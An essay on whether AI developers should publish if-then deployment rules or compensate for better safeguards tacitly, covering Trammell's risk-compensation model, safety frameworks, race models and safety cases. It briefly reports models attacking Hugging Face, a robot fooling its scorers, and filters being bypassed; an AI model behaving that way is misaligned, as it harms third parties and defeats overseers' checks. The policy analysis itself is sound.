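# Explicit deployment rules versus tacit risk compensation in AI development

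## What explicit deployment rules and tacit risk compensation are

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each unit of activity safer. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, for instance, offsetting some, all, or more than all of the safety the brakes added. The same can happen in AI development, where the safety measures are safeguards such as filters that stop harmful requests, or security against the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with a copy run it and strip out its refusals). When its safeguards improve, a developer can keep the added safety or offset it by releasing a more dangerous system.

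If the developer does this without saying so, and no document connects the safeguard with the release, that is tacit risk compensation. The alternative is an explicit deployment rule, or if-then commitment, which is a published statement that the developer may deploy a system with a given capability only if named safeguards are in place. Many of the largest AI companies now have such rules, in documents called safety frameworks. People disagree about whether a published rule is better than silence, including people who agree that AI could be very dangerous.

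### The example of car safety

The idea of risk compensation is known mostly through car safety. In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features mandatory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of how these rules had affected road deaths. His most confident result, as quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

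Peltzman argued that drivers have a demand for risk and respond to a safer car by driving more dangerously. He didn't claim that seat belts fail in a crash. Some of the harm then falls on people outside the car. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the finding, which he summarized as extra deaths among non-occupants offsetting the lives that regulation saved among occupants. In the abstract of his own longer version, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) is more cautious, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

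Later studies often found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger than it. Other studies found no offsetting. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and linked the standards to fewer occupant deaths and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with people outside the car.

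So a safety measure may lead to compensation, but this has to be measured case by case. Formal models of the choice show that the size of the effect depends partly on how much fear was holding people back before the measure was introduced. In the car case, the compensation was entirely tacit, which matters a good deal for AI. Drivers didn't announce that they would go ten miles an hour faster once they had seat belts, which is one reason economists had to look for the effect in the death statistics and disagreed about what they found.

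### Two developers, one release

Suppose two AI developers have each trained a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Both hold their models back at first, then release them after building the same filter, which blocks nearly every request for that kind of help.

One developer's launch post describes how good its model is at coding and says nothing else. The other developer had published a rule a year earlier that it would release a model with a specified ability only once a filter of a specified quality was running.

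On the day of release the danger is the same in both cases. The models are equally capable, the filters leak equally often, and in both cases the filter is the reason why the model is out at all. The developer with the rule has therefore also engaged in risk compensation. It just announced the trade in advance. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was quite open about this when it introduced its first set of rules: the arrangement, Anthropic wrote, gives the company an incentive to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". (Scaling here means making systems more capable.)

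The two developers use the same safeguard and make the same release, so they are equally cautious and differ only in whether they published a rule. If the filter isn't ready on release day, critics can cite the published rule that was broken, which they can't do with the silent developer. But the developer that published the rule has also told its staff, its competitors and legislators that releasing such a model is acceptable, and the silent developer never has. In practice, a rule may also make a developer more or less cautious about what it releases, and much of the dispute is about this effect.

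Explicitness also comes in degrees. Comparing the early frameworks in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) noted that Google DeepMind had published a set of dangerous capability levels and a range of possible safeguards, but would decide case by case which safeguards went with which level. An outsider could learn from such a document what the company was worried about, but could not tell whether a particular release had followed the rule.

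### The parts of a rule

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop these ideas in 2023, gives the general form as a commitment that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that an attempt to build and release a weapon of mass destruction has a substantial chance of success. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get that advice out of the deployed model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights. A developer that can't ensure both should not deploy or even store the model.

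A rule needs five parts to work in practice. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, specifies all five as follows (Anthropic, 2023).

1. A capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the rule demands stronger safeguards. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely after the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model belonged to level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.
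2. A test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic promised to test during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the amount of computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods), and every three months for improvements made after training. It meant the tests to trip early, with a sixfold margin before the real danger point.
3. The required safeguard. For level 3 this included security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to defeat and that even states could defeat only at significant expense. Before deployment, world-class experts also had to attack the model with its protections switched on, for at least dozens of hours per topic, and fail to extract anything that would significantly help with a catastrophe.
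4. The consequence if the safeguard is missing. Anthropic would pause training or delay deployment. If a model turned out to have passed the next level already, the company would lock down access to the weights at once, and its leadership would meet to decide whether to delete them.
5. A procedure for changing the rule. Changes needed the approval of the board after consultation with a second governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and had to appear in the public document before they took effect.

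A developer has much more discretion if any one of these is missing. Without a test, nobody knows when the threshold applies, and without a consequence, the safeguard is optional. The change procedure is easy to overlook but may matter as much as the rest, because a rule hardly constrains a company that can rewrite it on the morning of a release. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4.

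Many rules also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax the rule, usually because a competitor is not following a similar one. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a narrow clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened it considerably. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A wider clause gives the developer more freedom to decide as it goes, as a developer with no stated rule can.

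Escape clauses lead to the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to some stated baseline. The amount depends heavily on the baseline. A model that helps with weapons adds a great deal of risk compared with a world that has only search engines and textbooks, but it may add almost nothing if the baseline includes three competitors already selling a similar model. Under the second baseline, each company in turn can justify its release by pointing to the others. Anthropic recognized this in 2023 and excluded other companies' language models from its baseline, expressly to avoid a "race to the bottom".

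### How safety frameworks spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed such rules in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023. It said a good policy covers limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability, which are roughly the five parts above. METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. The rule would stop development only if dangerous capabilities appeared, so both groups could support it without first settling their disagreement. METR also suggested an escape clause, and said that a developer using it should tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

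Anthropic's policy, written with advice from ARC Evals, came out the same month. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a 27-page Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and would continue to develop only those that scored "high" or below. This is a plain case of announced compensation, since a model that scores "high" before safeguards can be deployed once they lower its score to "medium".

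Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024). Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised to write similar frameworks if they had not already. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and it should be possible to assess whether the company has breached them. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

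Not all of the signatories published a framework. Four more had joined the original sixteen by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute were among the signatories with no framework listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of who has published. The total was still twelve in March 2026, when Williams and Freund counted Anthropic and eleven others.

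Not all twelve frameworks are complete rules. In METR's comparison, all twelve companies describe deployment safeguards and a way of updating the document, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine say when or how often they will test, and nine name conditions for halting a deployment. Only seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) have all of these elements. The documents have grown since then. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading developers with new or fuller frameworks, but judges that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides.

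### What the dispute is about

METR edited its proposal a month after publishing it, because readers feared the proposal would seem to present such policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could agree on one. That worry has since grown into one of three views on whether a developer should publish its rules.

Supporters of explicit rules like that outsiders can read them, check them and catch a developer breaking them. They think a good rule should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show that the developer had broken it or that a claim behind it was false. Opponents fear that a written permission will make a risk seem acceptable to those who take it or to those who might have objected, an effect called legitimation. They also expect the permission to harden into official policy. A third group wants developers to publish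 their judgements of the risk and their reasons for going ahead, without a binding rule about what must follow. Anthropic moved partway towards this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause and began to issue Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the risk from its models and of its reasons for proceeding.

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether outsiders can check a rule and show that a developer broke it. If they can't, explicit rules lose most of their advantage over silence. The second is whether written permission makes people take more risk than they otherwise would, an assumption the case against publishing relies on heavily. The third is whether company rules become law, as they have begun to do in California, New York and the European Union. If they do, the wording of a voluntary document matters far more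 than its writers may have intended, and a badly chosen threshold could outlast the company that chose it.

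## How safety measures can lead a developer to take more risk

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell used a small model of how a developer decides what to release once its safeguards improve to work out when the extra risk it takes should offset some, all or more than all of the safety gain. He didn't claim to know how large this effect is in AI, but he offered one possible example. Training AI models on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

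### Trammell's model

A developer deploys an AI system, which either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The model has four quantities.

- S is the amount of safety work. People outside the company do this work first, and the developer then takes it as given.
- C is capability, meaning how powerful the system is, how widely the developer deploys it, or both. C = 0 is the most that anyone can deploy with no risk of catastrophe.
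- P is the probability of survival, and P = exp(−C/S), where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. More capability lowers P and more safety work raises it.
- k is how much better the developer considers life without the risky system than a catastrophe. If k is positive, the developer would rather have no such system than a catastrophe, which is presumably the usual view.

The developer gets a utility of zero from a catastrophe and C + k from survival. (Trammell picks the units of C so that one more unit of capability adds one unit of utility.) The developer's expected utility is therefore exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

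The derivative with respect to C is exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]. This is zero when C + k = S, so the developer's best choice is C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the developer chooses C = 0 and takes no risk.

Substituting that choice into the survival formula gives P = exp(−1 + k/S). When k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work lowers the probability of survival.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and P is 0.61. If the safety work doubles to S = 4, the developer chooses C = 3, and P falls to 0.47. If the developer had kept C at 1, P would have risen to 0.78.

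The developer's choice is reasonable, because its expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89. It gets much more out of the system if things go well. Trammell compares safety work to a fall in the price of capability. When S doubles, the developer can have twice the capability at the same risk. A shopper who finds carrots on sale may buy so many more that they end up with fewer potatoes, and the developer may likewise choose so much more capability that it ends up with less safety.

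The developer more than doubles its capability when S doubles because k stays fixed. Each extra unit of capability lowers the developer's chance of survival by a proportion that depends only on S, and doubling S halves that proportion. The same unit raises the developer's utility by a proportion 1/(C + k). The developer adds capability until this gain has also halved, so C + k doubles from 2 to 4. Since k is 1, C triples from 1 to 3.

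With k = 0, the developer would choose C = S, and P would be 0.37 however much safety work anyone did. Safety work raises the odds of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the developer would prefer a catastrophe to life without AI. The developer with more to lose becomes less safe because it started out by taking no risk. If aeroplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

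The result doesn't depend on the exponential curve. For example, if P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, the developer chooses C = √(S/3), and P is two thirds for any value of S.

### Adding a written rule

Trammell's model has no written rule, but it's easy to add one. (The numbers that follow come from this extension, not from Trammell.) Suppose again that k = 1 and S = 4, so that a developer without a rule would choose C = 3.

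A published rule that caps capability at C = 1 would raise P from 0.47 to 0.78, while one that permits C = 3 would leave P at 0.47. A rule that requires P to be at least 0.9 would limit C to about 0.42, since exp(−0.42/4) is 0.9.

So a rule lowers the risk only if it is stricter than the developer's own choice. Otherwise it changes only what outsiders can see, as in the earlier example of the two developers with the same filter.

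A rule can cap either capability or risk, and the two kinds of cap have different effects when safeguards improve. Under a fixed cap of C = 1, all further safety work raises the probability of survival, and P reaches 0.88 at S = 8. Under the rule that requires P of at least 0.9, the permitted capability doubles to 0.84 and P stays at 0.9. The second rule makes full compensation an explicit policy, though at a level of risk far below what the developer would have chosen. Most if-then commitments cap risk in this way.

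If a rule is strict enough to constrain the developer, the developer has an incentive to break it. At S = 4, the developer's expected utility is 1.56 under the cap of C = 1 and 1.89 without it, so it has a reason to rewrite the rule when the release is ready. The model treats k and the developer's beliefs as fixed, so it doesn't capture any effect that a written permission might have on people's willingness to take risks.

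### When the developer overrates its safeguards

So far we have assumed that the developer knows how good its safeguards are. Suppose S is really 4 but the developer believes it is 8. It chooses C = 7 and believes its probability of survival is 0.42, when it is actually 0.17.

A safeguard can seem more effective than it is. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people scoring it. Users may also find ways around a filter that its builders thought was solid. Companies may do safety work mainly for show, which makes the real risk harder to judge. Guest and colleagues therefore want external auditors to assess high-risk systems, partly because an auditor has less incentive than the developer to find that a system is safe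 to deploy.

In the example, an outside test that reveals the true S would bring the developer back from C = 7 to C = 3 and raise P from 0.17 to 0.47, a large gain without any rule. P would rise no further because the test corrects the developer's beliefs but doesn't make the developer more averse to risk.

A rule has the opposite weakness if the developer assesses its own work. If the rule requires P to be at least 0.9, a developer that believes S = 8 will allow itself C = 0.84, and the true P will be 0.81. This is far better than 0.17, but the developer has unknowingly broken its rule. Combining the rule with the outside test gives a P of 0.9.

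How much a test can achieve on its own depends on why developers take more risk than their critics would like. One reader of Trammell's model doubted that AI company staff and safety researchers want very different things, and thought they mostly disagree about how dangerous the systems are. Trammell thought their preferences differ too, but granted that the factual disagreement could well be the bigger reason. If it is, good testing would achieve much of what a rule would. If preferences matter more, a developer could accept every test result and still choose C = 3.

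### Where compensation fades

The model unrealistically assumes that capability can grow without limit and that each extra unit is as valuable as the last. At any given time, there is some level beyond which a more powerful or more widely deployed system would bring the developer no further benefit, even if it were perfectly safe. Once the developer reaches that level, it has no reason to respond to additional safety by making the system more powerful or deploying it more widely.

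The table shows Trammell's developer, again with k = 1, with no ceiling and with a ceiling at C = 3. (The choice of 3 is arbitrary.)

| Safety work S | C with no ceiling | P with no ceiling | C with ceiling of 3 | P with ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

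When the benefit of taking more risk has a ceiling, safety work first makes things worse and then better. Aviation seems to have followed this path. Early safety improvements led people to fly, and some of their planes crashed. Today, an airline that flew as recklessly as it liked would save its passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so nearly all the benefit of further safety work is safer flying. By contrast, driving slightly faster can win a stock car race, and studies of NASCAR have found especially strong evidence of risk compensation.

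One of Trammell's examples is heroin. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so dangerous. If someone made heroin as safe as alcohol, it might eventually become more popular than alcohol and kill more people than alcohol does now.

The sharp turn at the ceiling is an artefact of the simple model, and Trammell expects that in reality some compensation would remain no matter how safe a system became. He thinks compensation is probably partial in most cases. He expects it to be more than complete only if the developer prefers life without the system to a catastrophe and fear of one is keeping the system's capability far below the ceiling. Compensation also takes time, so a safety measure reduces risk in the meantime.

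### The dangerous valley

Trammell asks how safety work affects the probability of survival, which is a separate question from whether the developer's choice is good for everyone else. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, while much of the profit from a release goes to the company. Guest and colleagues argue that this mismatch creates a "dangerous valley" as a system becomes better aligned, meaning more likely to act as its developer intended.

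If alignment is very poor, even a selfish developer will withhold the system, because a catastrophe would ruin the developer too. If alignment is very good, the developer will release the system and a large accident is unlikely. In the middle range, the system is safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it but not safe enough for society to gain. Safety work that moves a system from very poor alignment into this range, and no further, leaves society worse off.

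Trammell's model can give a rough estimate of the effect on society. Suppose the developer has k = 1, as before, and society has k = 3 because it has more to lose. Suppose also, generously, that society benefits from capability as much as the developer does. Society's utility is 3 without the release. At S = 2, the developer releases a system with C = 1, and society's expected utility falls to 2.43. At S = 4 it is 2.83, still a loss. Society starts to gain from the release only at about S = 4.5.

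A developer can also enter the valley accidentally by misjudging the risk. The same problem arises earlier, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a system that could be dangerous even before release. It also applies to regulators, the public and anyone else who influences these decisions, if a safeguard reassures them too soon.

Guest and colleagues suggest licensing risky systems because a government's incentives may be closer to society's than a private company's. They also want strong protection for model weights, so that fewer people can push everyone into the valley on their own. A company's own deployment rule is a weaker remedy because the company that writes it gains from an early release. If it sets the threshold at the point where release becomes worthwhile for itself, the rule will mark the start of the valley rather than the end.

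### Are developers holding back at all?

Developers can respond to a safety measure by taking more risk only if they were holding back before. A driver who already has the accelerator on the floor can't respond to a seat belt by going faster. One reader raised this objection in the discussion of Trammell's model, saying that AI developers didn't seem to be giving up much for safety and perhaps never would. AI development might continue at nearly full speed until it ended in disaster or success. In that case there would be no compensation, and safety work would simply reduce risk.

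Trammell largely agreed about the present. Existing systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear was not making developers build systems much less capable than they could. But he thought there was a good chance this would change. If developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits and a large risk of catastrophe, they would have much more reason to hold back, and safety work would then have much more restraint to undo. The training pauses and withheld releases of 2026 fit his expectation, though they don't show how much capability developers are forgoing.

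The same reader made another point, which seems to me stronger for anyone deciding what safety work to do. Even if developers showed real restraint, most of the danger would come from the one that least believed in the risk. Much safety research helps people agree on how large the risk is, and such research can increase restraint. Trammell accepted this, and said that concern about compensation would then be a reason to make sure safety work kept helping people agree on the risk.

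### What races add

Trammell's developer has no rivals. Several recent models do include them, and they don't all point in the same direction.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. While the technology is advancing, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) rises with each advance. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology never advances past a certain ceiling. The ceiling is the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from going further. Making the technology safer lowers the hazard and raises the ceiling, so the firms can go further before they stop.

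In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize, and the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. Their formulas imply that the total hazard on the way to the ceiling is (β + γ/2 − λ₀)/κ, where β is how fast a firm's prize grows with its own technology and γ is how strongly its share depends on being ahead. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss risk compensation, but this total rises when λ₀ falls, which is more than full compensation. With β = 0.3, γ = 1 and κ = 0.4, halving λ₀ from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the probability of reaching the ceiling without a disaster from 0.37 to 0.22. If shares didn't depend on who was ahead (γ = 0), that probability would be 0.78 at λ₀ = 0.2, so rivalry accounts for much of the danger.

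Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives more reason for optimism about some kinds of safety work. Firms can slow down and speed up again, and disaster threatens only when the frontier is ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a steady speed. A low hazard beyond the threshold still encourages racing. But a faster-moving threshold encourages firms to pace themselves, because they can then grow almost as quickly without taking any risk.

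Suppose that a firm's profits grow at rate 2 with its own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's, and that the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant 0.3. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the formulas imply that all-out racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint by both firms is not. At nine tenths of top speed, the reverse is true. So a safeguard that makes crossing the threshold less deadly can have the opposite effect from research that raises the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress, so outside evaluators can be useful for revealing that progress as well as for checking safeguards.

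Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, firms put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Such a race is one thing that could prevent the restraint that Trammell's mechanism needs.

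A rule that slows one firm may slow the others too. According to University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the same research, a firm's credible commitment to caution should make its rivals more cautious. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker effect, with rivals slowing only part of the way. In Gan's illustrative example, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each lab to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% lowers this to 53.6%, while a common limit on the computing power used for capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, not an estimate, so the comparison matters more than the figures.

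A little experimental evidence also comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played competing technology companies online, in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

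Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in unsafe play between people facing a maximum risk of 60% and those facing 90%, although strong risk compensation should have produced more of it at 60%. The rival's last move did predict unsafe play, and players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, but these results come from exploratory analyses. Participants often played unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%, so there may have been little room for unsafe play to increase at a lower risk. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show what people would do when most of the harm would fall on others, as in the dangerous valley.

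## The case for explicit rules: they can be read, checked and shown false

The case for explicit rules comes mainly from people who expect developers to keep building more capable AI and who want each step to depend on conditions that outsiders can see. After METR proposed responsible scaling policies (RSPs), Hubinger defended the idea in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), and Karnofsky gave the most detailed example in 2024.

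All of them had ties to Anthropic. METR advised the company on its first policy. Evan Hubinger was a research scientist there and helped to draft it. Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since changed his view of binding rules. Their proposal lets a company like Anthropic keep building as long as it meets the conditions, so they had an interest in it, but their reasons for it still deserve an answer.

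### Three properties of a rule

People who praise published rules as "transparent" or "accountable" often run together three properties.

- A rule is transparent if outsiders can read what the developer is exchanging for what, such as which safeguard permits which release.
- It is checkable if evidence of compliance exists and outsiders can obtain it.
- It is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that the safeguard doesn't suffice or that the developer broke the rule.

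A rule can have one of these properties without the others. For example, in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

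OpenAI also published the perplexity of its own models over time, but the figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes, drawing on a TechCrunch report. If a rule used this measure today, everyone could read the threshold, but only OpenAI could check its models against it.

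A single theft would disprove a company's promise that no thief will ever obtain its model's weights, but the promise is hard to check because the company may hide a theft or never notice it. If the company instead promises to use "appropriate safeguards" after a committee has met, an auditor can confirm that the committee met, but no failure could show that the safeguards were inappropriate, because the company never said what they had to achieve.

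### Karnofsky's example, step by step

The threshold in Karnofsky's example is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of success with a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests "substantial" might mean more than 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise.

An outsider can argue with this threshold before any such model exists. They might say that 10% is much too high for a weapon that could kill so many people, or that Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. Under tacit compensation, they would have no threshold to argue with and couldn't tell whether the developer had thought about weapons advice.

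The developer then needs a test. Ideally, it would compare the success of people who have the model with that of people who have only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run this experiment, because the participants would be making real weapons. Developers can use harmless laboratory tasks instead, but these are slow and expensive, and in 2024 most tests were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than advising on a whole project, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be a useful adviser, but a good score doesn't show that a model would be one.

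If the developer publishes its tests and results, an outsider can see how close the model came to the threshold and judge how far to trust the tests. Karnofsky quotes an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models. Claude 3 Opus did better than an earlier model on one multiple-choice biology test and worse on some others, which made Anthropic suspect that it hadn't brought out the model's full ability. Opus stayed below the thresholds, but readers could see a reason to doubt that result. A developer with no published threshold might run the same tests and publish the scores. Outsiders would then learn something about the model, but not what score would have stopped the release.

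The safeguard on deployment is the easiest part for outsiders to test. The rule requires that determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and anyone can try once the model is public. By the time Karnofsky wrote, a team at the UK's AI Safety Institute had shown how easily the filters on the models of the day could be bypassed. Under the rule, a dependable way of extracting the advice would show that the developer was in breach, though an expert would have to confirm that the advice was any good, and the evidence would be too dangerous to publish in full. Under tacit compensation, the same finding would show only that the filter can be bypassed, because the developer never said how well it had to work.

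Security for the weights is much harder to observe. A single weakness can undo many good practices, so Google DeepMind and Anthropic both drew on guidelines from the research organization RAND that describe the protection needed against different kinds of thieves. An outsider can learn from a rule based on these guidelines which thieves the developer means to stop, but finding out whether it would stop them requires inspecting the company's systems. A theft that became public would also reveal a failure, but too late. If the developer has no rule, the outsider doesn't know what standard it is aiming for, and even an auditor with full access would have no stated standard to apply.

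Until both safeguards are ready, the developer must not deploy the model or even store it. Everyone can see a public release, so an outsider who also knows the test results and the state of the safeguards can tell whether it broke the rule. Storing the model leaves no public trace, so outsiders would have to rely on staff, the board or an auditor to report it. A developer that has published no rule breaks no promise whatever it does with the model. If it delays a release, outsiders can't tell whether it is being careful or hasn't finished the product.

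Once a company publishes its rule, outsiders can therefore read the whole exchange, but they can check little more than the filter without the company's help. Karnofsky accepted that the approach would probably need qualified external auditors and regulation in the long run. When METR compared the first three frameworks, it found only intentions to explore oversight by third parties or boards. People still dispute whether companies have complied with their rules.

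### Agreeing before the danger arrives

Karnofsky explains how his example rule could win the broad support that METR hoped for. People who expect AI to give expert weapons advice soon would expect the rule to produce important safeguards soon. People who think this is very far off, or will never happen, would expect the rule to require little more than some tests. The tests would show when the safeguards are due.

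Hubinger made a related argument to people who wanted AI development to pause immediately. If they wanted a pause rather than a permanent stop, they presumably had a condition in mind for ending it, and he said they should ask for that condition to go into the rule. He thought companies and governments didn't know how to respond to calls for a pause because the calls didn't ask for a particular policy, but that they could adopt a conditional rule. Even for people who wanted a permanent stop, he thought the best route was a rule with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

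He also thought that companies would accept strict conditions more readily if these applied only to future models, since people are more willing to give up possible future value than what they already have. This is plausible, but it is also a reason to doubt that companies would keep their promise. A developer bound by a strict rule gains from rewriting it once the valuable release is ready, as the extension of Trammell's model showed. One reader of Hubinger's post feared that safety advocates would obtain a rule they thought implied a later pause, and that companies would interpret it differently when the time came to pause.

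Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in 2026 suggests that the reader was right to worry. But it also shows an advantage of written rules, because critics could point to the dropped commitment. A developer with no written rule can become less cautious without leaving any record.

An early rule also helps the developer plan. If a company expects a model to reach the threshold in two years, it knows which safeguards it must have by then and can hire people to build them. By its own account, Anthropic greatly increased hiring in its security team and several others to have a reasonable chance of meeting the requirements for level 3. Karnofsky thinks this could lead to a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build good safeguards because they can't release powerful models without them. A developer with no stated rule might also invest in safeguards for fear of a catastrophe,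 but its staff would have no agreed target.

### Objecting before a release

If a developer publishes a rule well before it applies to any model, critics can object that the threshold is too high or the test too easy while there is still time to change them. If a developer has no rule, its critics may learn nothing until the model is released. METR therefore wanted policies to give third parties opportunities for critique and to prevent developers from changing the rules in a rushed or opaque way.

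The rule can also help staff. An employee worried about a weak filter can show that it falls short of what the company promised, rather than having to persuade managers that the release is unwise, which is a much broader argument. Anthropic's first policy also promised a procedure for reporting non-compliance that would allow anonymous feedback.

This doesn't help much if managers ignore objections or punish the people who make them. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report, two employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring months before its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but the executives continued testing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni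 argue that employees need well-defined procedures and the freedom to raise concerns without fear.

### Safety cases before training continues

By then OpenAI had proposed to make internal objections a formal part of its decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

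OpenAI's proposal is also an if-then rule, but it applies earlier than most and puts more of the burden on the developer. Karnofsky's example rule lets the developer continue until its tests suggest that the model is near the threshold, whereas OpenAI's requires the developer to make a case for continuing a frontier run before it does so, whatever its test results.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how this would work.

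1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
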